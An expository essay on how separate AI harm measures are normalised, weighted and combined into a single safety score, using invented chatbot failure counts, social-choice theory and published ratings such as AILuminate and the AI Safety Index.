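# Weighting Different Harms in a Single Risk Score: What Can Be Measured and What Must Be Chosen

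## How separate harms are combined into one score

A composite score is one number or grade computed from separate measures of several kinds of harm, called harm categories. People want these scores when they have a single decision to make. For example, a school may find that one chatbot leaks personal data more often while another gives worse replies to pupils who mention suicide, but it still has to choose one. Regulators deciding which company to inspect and journalists comparing companies face a similar problem.

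*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name for general-purpose chatbots. Its top-level grade is for non-technical users with yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?" Other scores, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, grade companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that none of the nine companies in the institute's summer index earned better than a C+. The article also cautioned that these grades combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, and do not certify how safely a given model performs in use.

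Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to produce combined scores. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who rank countries, describes two camps. "Aggregators" think a single score can capture something real, and they know it draws attention. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute. It notes that a combined score is easier to read than a long list of indicators but can hide serious failings in some dimensions.

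### Three systems and no obvious winner

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose a tester holds 10,000 conversations with each of three chatbots and counts three kinds of failure.

| Invented figures: failures per 10,000 test conversations | Dangerous self-harm replies | Privacy leaks | Weapons-related help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| System B | 100 | 500 | 20 |
| System C | 160 | 320 | 32 |

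Some comparisons of this sort are easy. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every harm and better on at least one. System A would dominate a fourth system with counts of 210, 120 and 40, and anyone who wants fewer failures of each kind could discard that fourth system without asking how a privacy leak compares with anything else. (The discarded system might still be the cheapest. Dominance holds only for the criteria in the table.)

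None of Systems A, B and C is better than another on every harm. System A leaks the least private data but has the worst record on self-harm and weapons. System B is the reverse, and System C falls between them in every column. Adding up each row would rank the systems, but it would treat one privacy leak as equal to one piece of weapons-related help, and nobody has yet defended that exchange rate.

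Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training techniques meant to improve one dimension of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If developers reduce one harm by increasing another, the products they sell may often be better than competing products on some harms and worse on others.

### Facts about harm, facts about people, and decisions

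Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, usually with explicit weights. British civil servants use it to narrow down long lists of policy options. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) covers 61 applications to environmental and energy problems, with 3 to 51 detailed objectives each. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) describes the usual steps. Analysts structure the problem, record how each option performs on each criterion, ask selected people about their preferences, calculate an overall value, and test how much that value depends on the assumptions.

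The guide says that assessments of performance should come from objective evidence or, where there is none, from subject matter experts, who should not express preferences in that role. Preferences should come from "decision stakeholders", and the analyst should not rely on their views about performance. This separation helps avoid a common confusion that arises when a panel gives each product a single mark out of 100 for privacy. The mark combines how often the product leaks data with how much the panel dislikes leaks, and nobody can later separate the two.

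A composite score needs a further distinction, because "preference" covers both an attitude that a researcher can measure and a choice that someone has to make. Three things are at stake:

- *How much harm occurs.* This is a question about the world, and the tester's 500 privacy leaks for System B are evidence on it.
- *How much people mind the harm.* This is also a question of fact, though the fact concerns people's attitudes. A survey might find that most respondents would put up with five privacy leaks to prevent one dangerous self-harm reply.
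- *How much the harm should count in the score.* This is a decision. The survey can inform it without making it, since the respondents may not be the people whose data leaks, or the rater may think that the public takes too little account of harm to children.

The British procedure turns attitudes into a decision by appointing stakeholders and using their answers as the weights. That can be sensible, but someone chose those stakeholders, and a different group might have produced different weights.

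### Choosing the categories

Building a score starts with a list of harms, and any harm left off the list has a weight of zero. Incident reports can show which harms occur, and statistics can show which measures overlap, but people have to choose where one category ends and the next begins, and which harms to leave out. For AILuminate, a working group open to anyone chose the hazards by consensus. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the process had no public comment period, and that the benchmark ignores bias as well as "untestable" hazards such as environmental impact. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for content safety, reports one average that excludes spam and flooding because the labels for that category are much more ambiguous than the rest.

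How a rater divides the remaining harms into categories also affects how much each harm counts. Suppose the rater of Systems A, B and C gives three categories equal weight, so privacy makes up a third of the score. If the rater then splits privacy into leaks of bank details and leaks of home addresses, there are four categories, each with a quarter of the weight. Privacy now makes up half the score, even though the systems have not changed and nobody has argued that privacy matters more.

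The same arithmetic applies to AILuminate, whose official test has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts each. The overall score is the percentage of all responses that break the rules. Three categories (sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content) concern sex, and together they contain a quarter of the prompts. Fraud, hacking, theft, drug crimes, labour trafficking and the illegal manufacture of firearms share a single category, nonviolent crimes, which contains a twelfth of the prompts. There may be good reasons for these category boundaries, but they affect how much a given failure rate on fraud can change the overall score.

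Overlap between categories has a similar effect. If two measures track the same underlying problem, that problem receives the sum of their weights. A common response is to remove measures that are highly correlated with others, but the OECD doubts that correlation can establish double counting. In an index of how ready firms were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. Depending on what the index is for, including both could be seen as double counting or as covering two aspects of adopting a technology that each deserve a place.

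Splitting also affects people who set weights by judgement instead of by formula. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied what happens to weights when an objective is presented in more detail. Later studies have usually found that people give the detailed version more weight in total, which is known as the splitting bias. Marttunen and colleagues reviewed five experiments, all of which found a difference between split and unsplit objectives. The bias has appeared even when experimenters told participants to avoid it. One explanation, given in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they see, then adjust towards their real views but stop too soon.

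The evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that averages over a large group tend towards equal weights anyway and do not describe what any individual did. In the experiment reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, dividing an attribute sometimes lowered its weight and sometimes raised it. The paper's explanation is that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they feel about them. On either explanation, the weights depend on how the list is laid out.

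One remedy is to weight the broad headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts, so that privacy keeps its third however many parts it has. But this seems to introduce another bias. People avoid giving main headings very high or very low weights, so an item under a heading with many items ends up with less weight than an item under one with few. Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this in their real cases too.

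### Measuring and normalising

Measurement relies mostly on evidence, but a rater must first decide what counts as a failure. Under AILuminate's rules, medical or legal advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. The rules also require each response to be labeled violating or nonviolating, so a mild violation counts as much as a grave one. Automated evaluators assign these labels, and their designers prioritized catching unsafe responses, even though this meant wrongly flagging many safe ones. How often each error happens can be measured, but which error is worse is a value judgment.

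Test failures also don't measure harm directly. A privacy leak in a test conversation injures nobody, and the number of people a system would injure in use depends on who uses it and for what. Ghosh and colleagues state that their taxonomy was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. *SHARP* (2026), which scores language models on four dimensions of social harm, includes a similar caveat that its harm intensities come from judges' assessments and are not calibrated probabilities of real-world harm.

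Normalisation puts measures with different units or ranges on a common numerical scale. The OECD lists nine methods. One of the most familiar, min-max, gives the best option on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others proportionally in between. On privacy, System A gets 1 and System B gets 0. System C gets 0.45, because its 320 leaks are 180 fewer than System B's, and the range from best to worst is 400. Ranking the systems instead would put C second on every measure without showing how far apart the systems are.

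Neither method is wrong, and the result can depend on which one the rater picks and which systems are compared. If the tester adds a system with 1,000 privacy leaks, the range grows to 900 and the min-max gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.44, although both behave as before. Normalisation also does not make the columns equivalent. The British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) scores every criterion from 0 to 100 and still warns that a unit on one scale does not necessarily equal a unit on another.

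### Weighting, combining and grading

A weight is the number that multiplies a category's normalised score before the scores are added. Some techniques for setting weights are statistical and others rely on asking people, but the OECD says of all of them that "weights are essentially value judgements." Equal weighting is also a value judgement, because it implies that every variable is worth the same, and it can hide the fact that nobody had a basis for choosing other weights.

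Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. In a worked example in the same British guidance, four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, and the leading option scores 85 points to the runner-up's 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the runner-up wins by 83 to 82.5. Recalculating the scores with different weights can show how fragile a ranking is, but not which set of weights is right.

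Weights can also enter before the official weighting step. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, gives each request a severity level from 1 to 5 and multiplies the score of the model's response by that level. A maximally harmful response therefore scores 5 at the top level and 1 at the bottom, so one such response at level 5 counts as much as five at level 1. This weighting is not visible in how the benchmark averages its results.

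The most common way to combine the scores is to add them:

overall score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3)

Adding weighted scores is a compensatory rule, so a good result on one harm can make up for a bad result on another. It also assumes that the trade-off between any two harms doesn't depend on the level of a third. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for people who answer a weighting question with "it depends". Someone might say that a leaked home address matters more in a system that also helps people build weapons. Simple addition gives the wrong answer for that person, whatever the weights.

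Some benchmarks do not combine every measure into one score. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests whether a model understands a person's circumstances and gives advice that the person could carry out. Its overall score combines comprehension, capability, tone and honesty, with triple weight on the first two. It excludes harm so that a fluent answer cannot make up for unsafe advice. The results give this choice some support. Among the stronger of the 15 models tested, capability scores differed by more than one point while average harm scores all fell between 2.6 and 3.1, so a high capability score was a poor predictor of harm.

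The final step is to convert the score into a grade. AILuminate divides a system's rate of violating responses by that of a reference system. The reference is the worse of the two best-scoring systems among those that are relatively open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", above 0.5 and up to 1.5 is "Good", above 1.5 but below 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, a violation rate of 0.1 per cent or less. If the reference system's violation rate is 2 per cent, a system at 2.9 per cent is "Good" and one at 3.1 per cent is "Fair".

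Evidence can show whether a gap that small is real. Often it will not be, because the margin of error on a result can span more than one grade, as Ghosh and colleagues note. The benchmark's designers chose where to set the cutoff, and they chose to grade against the best small open models of the day instead of a fixed level of safety. MLCommons, the consortium that runs AILuminate, publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall grade, so a school worried mainly about self-harm can look up that grade.

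## What a weight means and why separate measurements do not fix it

### When adding is legitimate

Adding weighted scores describes some people's preferences correctly and others' wrongly, and decision analysts have worked out where the line falls. For n harm categories, the general formula is

V = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here v₁ converts x₁, a system's result in the first category, to a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights add up to 1. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more categories, such a formula can represent someone's preferences if and only if the categories are "mutually preferentially independent". They cite the economist Gérard Debreu and a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa for this result.

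This condition requires a person's trade-offs within any group of categories to stay the same whatever the results in the other categories. People who answer a weighting question with "it depends" break it.

*Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) gives the example of a house buyer for whom the value of extra space depends on the price. If the house is cheap, the buyer has money left for parties and can use the space, but if it is expensive, extra space only means more cleaning. No fixed number of points per square metre can describe this buyer's preferences. Morton's other example comes from health economics, where analysts multiply years of life by a factor for the quality of those years. If they added the two instead, a treatment that extended life by zero years would still earn points for the quality of those zero years.

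Even when an additive formula exists, scoring each category separately may not find it. Smith and Dyer imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length, and a term for consumption. These preferences pass the test because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If an analyst asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. In the additive formula, however, the halfway point is about 0.45, because the person would give up as many years to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as from 0.45 to 1. An analyst who uses 0.6, treats the other two attributes the same way and adds the results may rank options in the wrong order, and this error arises before anyone has chosen a weight.

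The usual defence is that people can judge the size of an improvement within one category without reference to anything else. Smith and Dyer point out that much applied work relies on this assumption without stating it. Some economists doubt that such judgments have a clear meaning, because no choice a person could make would reveal them.

### Weights as exchange rates

The example of Systems A, B and C is easier to follow if all failures within a category are equally bad and the scores measure harm instead of safety. In each category, the best of the compared systems then gets 0 and the worst gets 1, so a lower total is better.

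On this scale, one extra failure in a category raises the total by the category's weight divided by its range, the gap between its highest and lowest counts. Dividing one category's increase by another's gives the exchange rate between them. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a "value trade-off", the amount an option must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another.

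Suppose the rater gives the three harms equal weight and adds the raw counts. System A has 340 failures, System C has 512 and System B has 620, so A ranks safest. Now suppose the rater rescales each harm from 0 to 1 before weighting them equally. System A scores 1 on self-harm, 0 on privacy and 1 on weapons, an average of 0.67. System B scores 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.33. System C averages 0.58, so B ranks safest.

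Both raters could truthfully say that they weighted the harms equally, but they applied different exchange rates. Adding raw counts makes one weapons failure equal to one privacy leak. Dividing each count by its range (100 for self-harm, 400 for privacy and 20 for weapons) makes one weapons failure equal to 5 self-harm replies or 20 privacy leaks. To reproduce the raw-count result from the rescaled scores, a rater would need weights of about 19 per cent for self-harm, 77 per cent for privacy and 4 per cent for weapons.

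The rate of 20 privacy leaks per weapons failure came from the gaps between the best and worst of three systems. Nobody chose it, so it would match anyone's considered view only by coincidence. Choosing between A and B means deciding whether avoiding 100 dangerous self-harm replies and 20 weapons failures is worth 400 more privacy leaks. A more careful count would make those three numbers more accurate, but it would not settle whether the trade is worth making.

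This is also why it makes little sense to ask whether weapons-related help is "more important" than privacy. A harm's weight should reflect how much the full difference between the worst and best results matters, and it should grow if that difference grows. Someone might think weapons-related help is the worst harm on the list and still give it a tiny weight, if the systems differ by only one weapons failure in 10,000 conversations.

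People who rate importance directly do not seem to adjust their weights to the range. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which weights from direct ratings did not change with the range. Weights did change when participants used swing weighting, which asks about the move from worst to best, or answered questions about explicit trade-offs, but by less than the theory requires.

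### How a bad system can change the winner

If we add a System D with 1,100 dangerous self-harm replies, 100 privacy leaks and 220 weapons failures, System A dominates it, because A has the same number of leaks and far fewer failures of the other two kinds. No sensible buyer would choose D, so adding it should not affect the choice between A and B.

| Equal weights applied to | A | B | C | D | Winner | One weapons failure equals |
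|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 340 | 620 | 512 | 1,420 | A | 1 self-harm reply or 1 leak |
| Rescaled scores, without D | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.58 | – | B | 5 self-harm replies or 20 leaks |
| Rescaled scores, with D | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 | A | 5 self-harm replies or 2 leaks |

When scores are rescaled, adding D widens the range for self-harm from 100 to 1,000 and the range for weapons from 20 to 200. This shrinks the rescaled differences between A and B in those categories, while the privacy range stays at 400, so System A moves from last place to first. This is a rank reversal, in which adding or removing one option reverses the order of two others. Adding D also changes the exchange rates between harms to ones few people would defend, with one privacy leak now counting as much as two and a half dangerous self-harm replies. The company that makes System A could benefit from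 entering a poor system like D in the comparison.

The rater can prevent the reversal by changing the weights whenever the ranges change. To keep the old exchange rates after D is added, the rater would need to give self-harm and weapons a weight of about 48 per cent each and privacy about 5 per cent. System B then beats A again, by 0.05 to 0.10.

Another solution is to fix the ends of each scale in advance, regardless of which systems are being compared. This stops the reversals, but someone still has to choose the ends. If the rater runs every scale from 0 to 1,000 failures, equal weights give the same order as the raw counts, and A wins. A shorter scale for weapons would make each weapons failure count for more. In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, Welsch notes the same difficulty with environmental indices that measure pollution against official targets. The targets stop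 new data from shifting the scale, but he notes that the choice of targets is always partly arbitrary.

### Why importance does not fit a sum

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, argue that most builders of composite scores make a basic mistake by giving larger weights to the variables they consider more important and then adding the weighted values. Munda and Nardo prove that weights in a sum cannot represent importance.

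The proof compares two countries that differ on only two variables. The second country is one unit lower on variable j and higher on variable r by an amount S, which is just enough to give both countries the same total. The loss is the weight of j times 1, and the gain is the weight of r times S. Since these must be equal,

S = wⱼ / wᵣ

The weights therefore determine how much of one variable makes up for one unit of another, and this rate is the same whatever the countries' starting values.

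Weights have to change with the units of measurement, even when people's views about what matters stay the same. Someone who thinks that protecting species matters more than economic output will think so whether statisticians report output in total or per person. In Munda and Nardo's example, losing one percentage point of protected species is as bad as losing 100 million euros of output. In a country of one million people, that is 100 euros per person, so switching to output per person reduces the ratio of the two weights from 100 million to 100. Normalisation does not remove the problem. If the analyst divides each country's figure by the highest country's, the same loss is 0.001 of the highest total output but about 0.003 of the highest output per person.

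Munda and Nardo object to how people choose weights, not to addition itself. A rater who starts from exchange rates between harms can add scores without contradiction. With three harms, two exchange rates are enough. If one weapons failure equals 20 leaks and one self-harm reply equals 4 leaks, all three weights follow from the requirement that they sum to 1. Munda and Nardo accept this method, but they stress that it is much harder than rating importance and that it needs scores without uncertainty.

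For weights that express importance, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, recommend a different kind of rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. The rater compares the options in pairs, and each category's entire weight goes to whichever option does better in it, however small the difference. No normalisation is necessary. With equal weights, System B beats System A by two categories to one.

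The drawback is that the size of a difference no longer matters. System B would still beat System A by two to one if its privacy leaks rose from 500 to 5,000.

### Stated weights and actual influence

Readers often assume that a rating's weights show what drives the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) tested this assumption in *Ratings and rankings*. They measured a category's influence by its "main effect", the share of the variation in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if that category were held fixed. When the category and the overall score have a linear relationship, the main effect equals their squared correlation.

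They begin with an invented university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores vary much more than the other two, they will dominate the result. Putting all three on a scale with the same spread removes that problem, but correlations between the scores can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the main effects are 0.66 each for teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the formula gives them equal weight.

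Real indices also show a gap between a component's weight and its influence. The United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009 gave life expectancy and income a third of the weight each, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. All four had similar influence, with main effects from 0.78 to 0.84, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic." In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but one accounted for about two thirds of the variation and the other for less than a tenth. Saltelli and colleagues rescaled the main effects for the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking to add up to 100 per cent. Employers' opinions, weighted at 10 per cent, had an influence of 24 per cent, while the ratio of staff to students, weighted at 20 per cent,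 had an influence of 9 per cent.

A component's influence on an index can match its stated importance. When the Human Development Index changed in 2010 to three components with equal weights, their main effects were also close to equal. But it may be impossible to find weights that produce this match. Paruolo and colleagues looked for such weights in five indices, and in four of them at least one weight would have had to be negative.

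It is less clear that a rater should want influence to match importance. A category's influence depends on which options are being compared. If every chatbot refused all requests for help with weapons, that category would have no influence whatever its weight, but this would not be a reason to think weapons matter less.

A main effect also doesn't show whether the overall score gets better or worse as a harm increases. In the rescaled comparison of Systems A, B and C, the systems that leak more private data get better overall scores, because they happen to have fewer failures of the other two kinds. The final ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking on privacy, even though privacy has a third of the weight. The squared correlations with the overall score don't show this reversal. They are 0.97 for self-harm, 0.97 for weapons and 0.89 for privacy, which looks balanced.

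### Categories as voters

Condorcet's rule treats each category as a voter, and economists have studied the trouble with voting rules closely. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the preferences of several people. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate it with performance measures as the voters and AI models as the candidates. (Disagreement among real people about the weights is a separate problem.)

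Applied to harm categories, the theorem starts with at least three systems and at least two categories, each of which ranks the systems from least harm to most. No rule for combining these rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of category rankings.
- The result is a complete and consistent order, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
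- If every category puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- There is no "dictator", a single category whose preferences always prevail whatever the other categories show.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each category orders A and B, and not on where any third system stands.

Majority voting between pairs breaks the consistency requirement. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using three older models and three measures: accuracy, speed and output length. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so the results form a circle with no overall winner. They searched through sets of three measures and found circles like this in 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

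Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles but violates the last condition. On the world history questions, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so only Opus lost a place on speed, which reversed the overall order of the two. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

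How much this matters depends on which of Arrow's conditions a rater is willing to give up. Gordienko and colleagues would drop the requirement that a rule work for every combination of rankings, since real measures tend to follow patterns. In one such pattern, called "single-peaked", the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure has one highest-ranked position and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Systems A, C and B form such a line, with one end ranked highest on privacy and the opposite end ranked highest on the other two harms. If an odd number of measures fit this pattern, majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

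The data partly support this solution. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking for 94 per cent of nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and exam subjects, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. But the success rate was 100 per cent for sets of three accuracy measures, which track nearly the same thing, and 81 per cent for sets of one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures. A safety rating that combines quite different harms is probably closer to the second case.

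A consistent majority ranking still involves a choice of weights, because each category gets one vote. If the rater split privacy into two categories, as in the earlier example, and A did better on both, B's two-to-one win over A would become a tie.

Welsch suggests dropping the condition about third systems when the list of options is fixed, as in a one-off ranking of countries. That seems reasonable, but ratings of AI systems keep having to add new systems. A rater could instead give up a complete ranking and publish a shortlist. Gordienko and colleagues propose the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Majority comparisons gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a single model that beat all the others on another 21. The method narrowed the list of models on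 18 of the remaining 19.

It may even be acceptable for one harm category to act as a dictator. For example, a regulator might decide that weapons-related help should determine the ranking whenever systems differ on it. Giving one voter that much power is unfair to the others, but harm categories have no such claim to fair treatment. The regulator would still have to choose this rule, because no test result could show that it is the right one.

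### What comparisons between categories add

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings and so discard most of what the testers measured. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to include numerical measures of well-being, and asked which comparisons between people those numbers would have to support. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) summarises how different rules need different comparisons. Adding up well-being requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off person requires comparing levels of well-being, to determine who is worst off. Some other rules require comparing ratios.

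Separate counts of each harm do not determine how to compare one harm with another. A rater who adds the harms together must decide whether 100 more dangerous replies about self-harm are worse than 400 more privacy leaks. A rater who instead judges each system by its worst category must decide whether 500 leaks are worse than 200 dangerous replies.

Measuring each category of harm more precisely does not establish how to compare one category with another. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas keep the same ranking when the measurement scales change. Welsch summarises the results, which depend on how freely the scales can change.

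| Changes of scale that must not affect the ranking | Formulas that pass |
|---|---|
| A separate unit and a separate zero point for each category | Ranking by one category alone |
| A separate zero point for each category, but one unit for all | Weighted sum |
| A separate unit for each category, with zero fixed and all values positive | Weighted product |
| One unit for all categories, with zero fixed and all values positive | Many, including the weighted sum and the weighted product |

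The findings also assume that the ranking covers every pair of possible results, moves in the right direction when results improve, and does not jump when the data change slightly.

The first row describes categories such as temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both their unit and their zero. Even if such categories were measured to ten decimal places, the only possible index would still be a dictatorship, in which one category alone determines the ranking. Mixing kinds of scale does not help either. Welsch notes that some water quality indices combine temperature with amounts of pollutants, and that no formula can do this without the result depending on the choice of scale.

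Min-max normalisation rescales each category from 0 to 1, so it gives the same scores whatever the original units. But the best and worst systems in the comparison determine the new units. The method therefore avoids the problem in the first row of the table only by making the order of two systems depend on a third, which is why System D could reverse the ranking.

### Multiplying instead of adding

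Failure counts have a natural zero, so they belong in the third row if a rater wants each harm to keep its own unit. The formula that passes is a weighted product,

H = x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × x₃^a₃

in which each harm's count has an exponent instead of a weight, and a lower H is better. The exponents are positive and can be set to add up to 1. Weymark and Tsui (1997) proved the underlying theorem about people's well-being in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. It applies to harms as well, with the direction reversed.

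Changing the unit for one harm multiplies every system's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Welsch shows how an average differs, using Dutch pollution figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The simple average fell from 258 to 255, an apparent improvement. If the phosphorus is instead expressed as an equivalent amount of nitrogen, which is ten times as large, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650, an apparent deterioration. The geometric mean, which is a product with equal exponents, falls in both cases.

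The same happens with the chatbots if a tester reports weapons failures per million conversations, because they are rare, and the other harms per 10,000. System A's 40 becomes 4,000 and System B's 20 becomes 2,000. The raw totals are then 4,300 for A and 2,600 for B, so B wins instead of A. If the score is instead a product of the counts with equal exponents, A wins in either unit, scoring 93 to B's 100 in the original units. Adding System D doesn't change this, since each system's product uses only its own counts.

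*Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking with several criteria, recommends multiplication partly because it removes the choice of normalisation, which the tutorial describes as an important source of subjectivity. This is an advantage, but the rater still has to choose the exponents. Welsch assumes that the weights are given, perhaps by experts or opinion polls, and the theorem restricts only their sign.

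They can easily decide the result. Compared with System A, System B has half as many self-harm and weapons failures and five times as many privacy leaks. If privacy has exponent p and the other two harms share the remaining 1 − p in any proportion, B's product divided by A's is

5^p × 0.5^(1 − p)

This is less than 1, and B wins, when p is below about 0.30. Equal exponents set p at 0.33, so A wins only because of a small difference in p that no test of the chatbots could justify.

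An exponent also sets an exchange rate, but between percentage changes rather than numbers of failures. With equal exponents, doubling one harm cancels out halving another, whatever their starting levels. A rise from one weapons failure to two therefore counts as much as a rise from 1,000 privacy leaks to 2,000. Some raters may like this emphasis on the first few failures, while others would find it absurd.

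Zeros are a more serious problem, because a system with no weapons failures gets a product of zero, which is a perfect score, even if it leaks data in every conversation. Any two such systems tie, however much they differ on the other harms. Weymark and Tsui showed that no formula can fix this while keeping the other assumptions. When zeros are possible, no continuous ranking that is independent of the units will always rate a system as better when one harm falls and the rest stay the same. Adding 1 to every count would avoid the zeros, but then the units would matter again.

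The conditions are even more restrictive when a category can take negative values, as it would if it recorded the change in failures since last year. The only rankings that then meet the conditions are dictatorships. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a simpler proof of this result.

Other rules become possible if the rater gives up some of the assumptions. If sudden jumps are acceptable, the rater can rank systems by weapons failures first and use the other harms only to break ties. That rule works in any units and with zeros, though it is close to a dictatorship. If the rater states an exchange rate, the harms can be added again. "One weapons failure equals 20 leaks" means the same thing whichever unit the tester reports, as long as the rater converts the weights along with the counts. The theorem excludes the weighted sum only for raters who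 want both fixed weights and complete freedom to change units.

The demand that units never matter is also open to question. The figures of 4,000 and 2,000 weapons failures came from a change of unit, but they could also describe systems that really did help with weapons in 40 and 20 per cent of conversations. The product with equal exponents ranks System A first in both cases. A rater might reasonably treat the two cases differently, and decide that weapons failures at such rates outweigh everything else.

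Morreau and Weymark trace this problem to the standard framework, which treats a real change and a change of units alike when they produce the same numbers. Sen had noticed the problem but proposed no solution. Morreau and Weymark propose adding the measurement scale to the information the rule uses. In their example, society maximises total well-being until someone falls below a threshold, then gives priority to the worst-off. The threshold is a real level of well-being, so its number changes when the units do. A safety rater could likewise add up harms but give priority to weapons harms once a system helps with weapons in more than 1 per cent of conversations. The rater would have to choose that threshold as well as the exchange rates.

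## How published AI safety ratings set their weights

Some AI safety ratings grade companies on their practices, and others grade AI systems on their outputs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which mostly grades practices. The summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including governance and information sharing.

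SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only what companies have put in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the documents in which 12 companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. The scores measure promises, which companies may break. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

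AILuminate grades what chatbots write, while two other benchmarks grade how AI agents behave as they carry out tasks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests of whether robots stay within their permissions and accept human control. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests healthcare agents that talk to simulated patients, book appointments and request prescriptions.

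| Rating by | What it rates | Weights between main categories | Weights within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies, mostly their practices | Equal, six domains | Each reviewer decides |
| Stelling and colleagues | Companies' written safety frameworks | Equal, four dimensions | The authors decide |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Chatbot responses (AILuminate) | Equal, 12 hazards | Every violation counts the same |
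| Qin and colleagues | Robot behaviour | Equal by default, four families of metrics | Equal by default |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | Healthcare agents' conversations | Unequal, six dimensions | AI judges give one score per dimension |

The Safety Index's Current Harms domain comes closer to rating outcomes. Its nine indicators include results on four sets of safety benchmarks and each company's record of serious incidents. The other five domains cover testing, safety plans, research, governance and disclosure.

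This difference matters for Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai has a C- on Current Harms and Meta has a D-. Meta has the better grade in four of the other five domains, and both companies fail the remaining one. The institute averages the six domains, so each counts for 17 per cent. Meta finishes fourth with 1.32 points, and Z.ai finishes fifth with 0.88.

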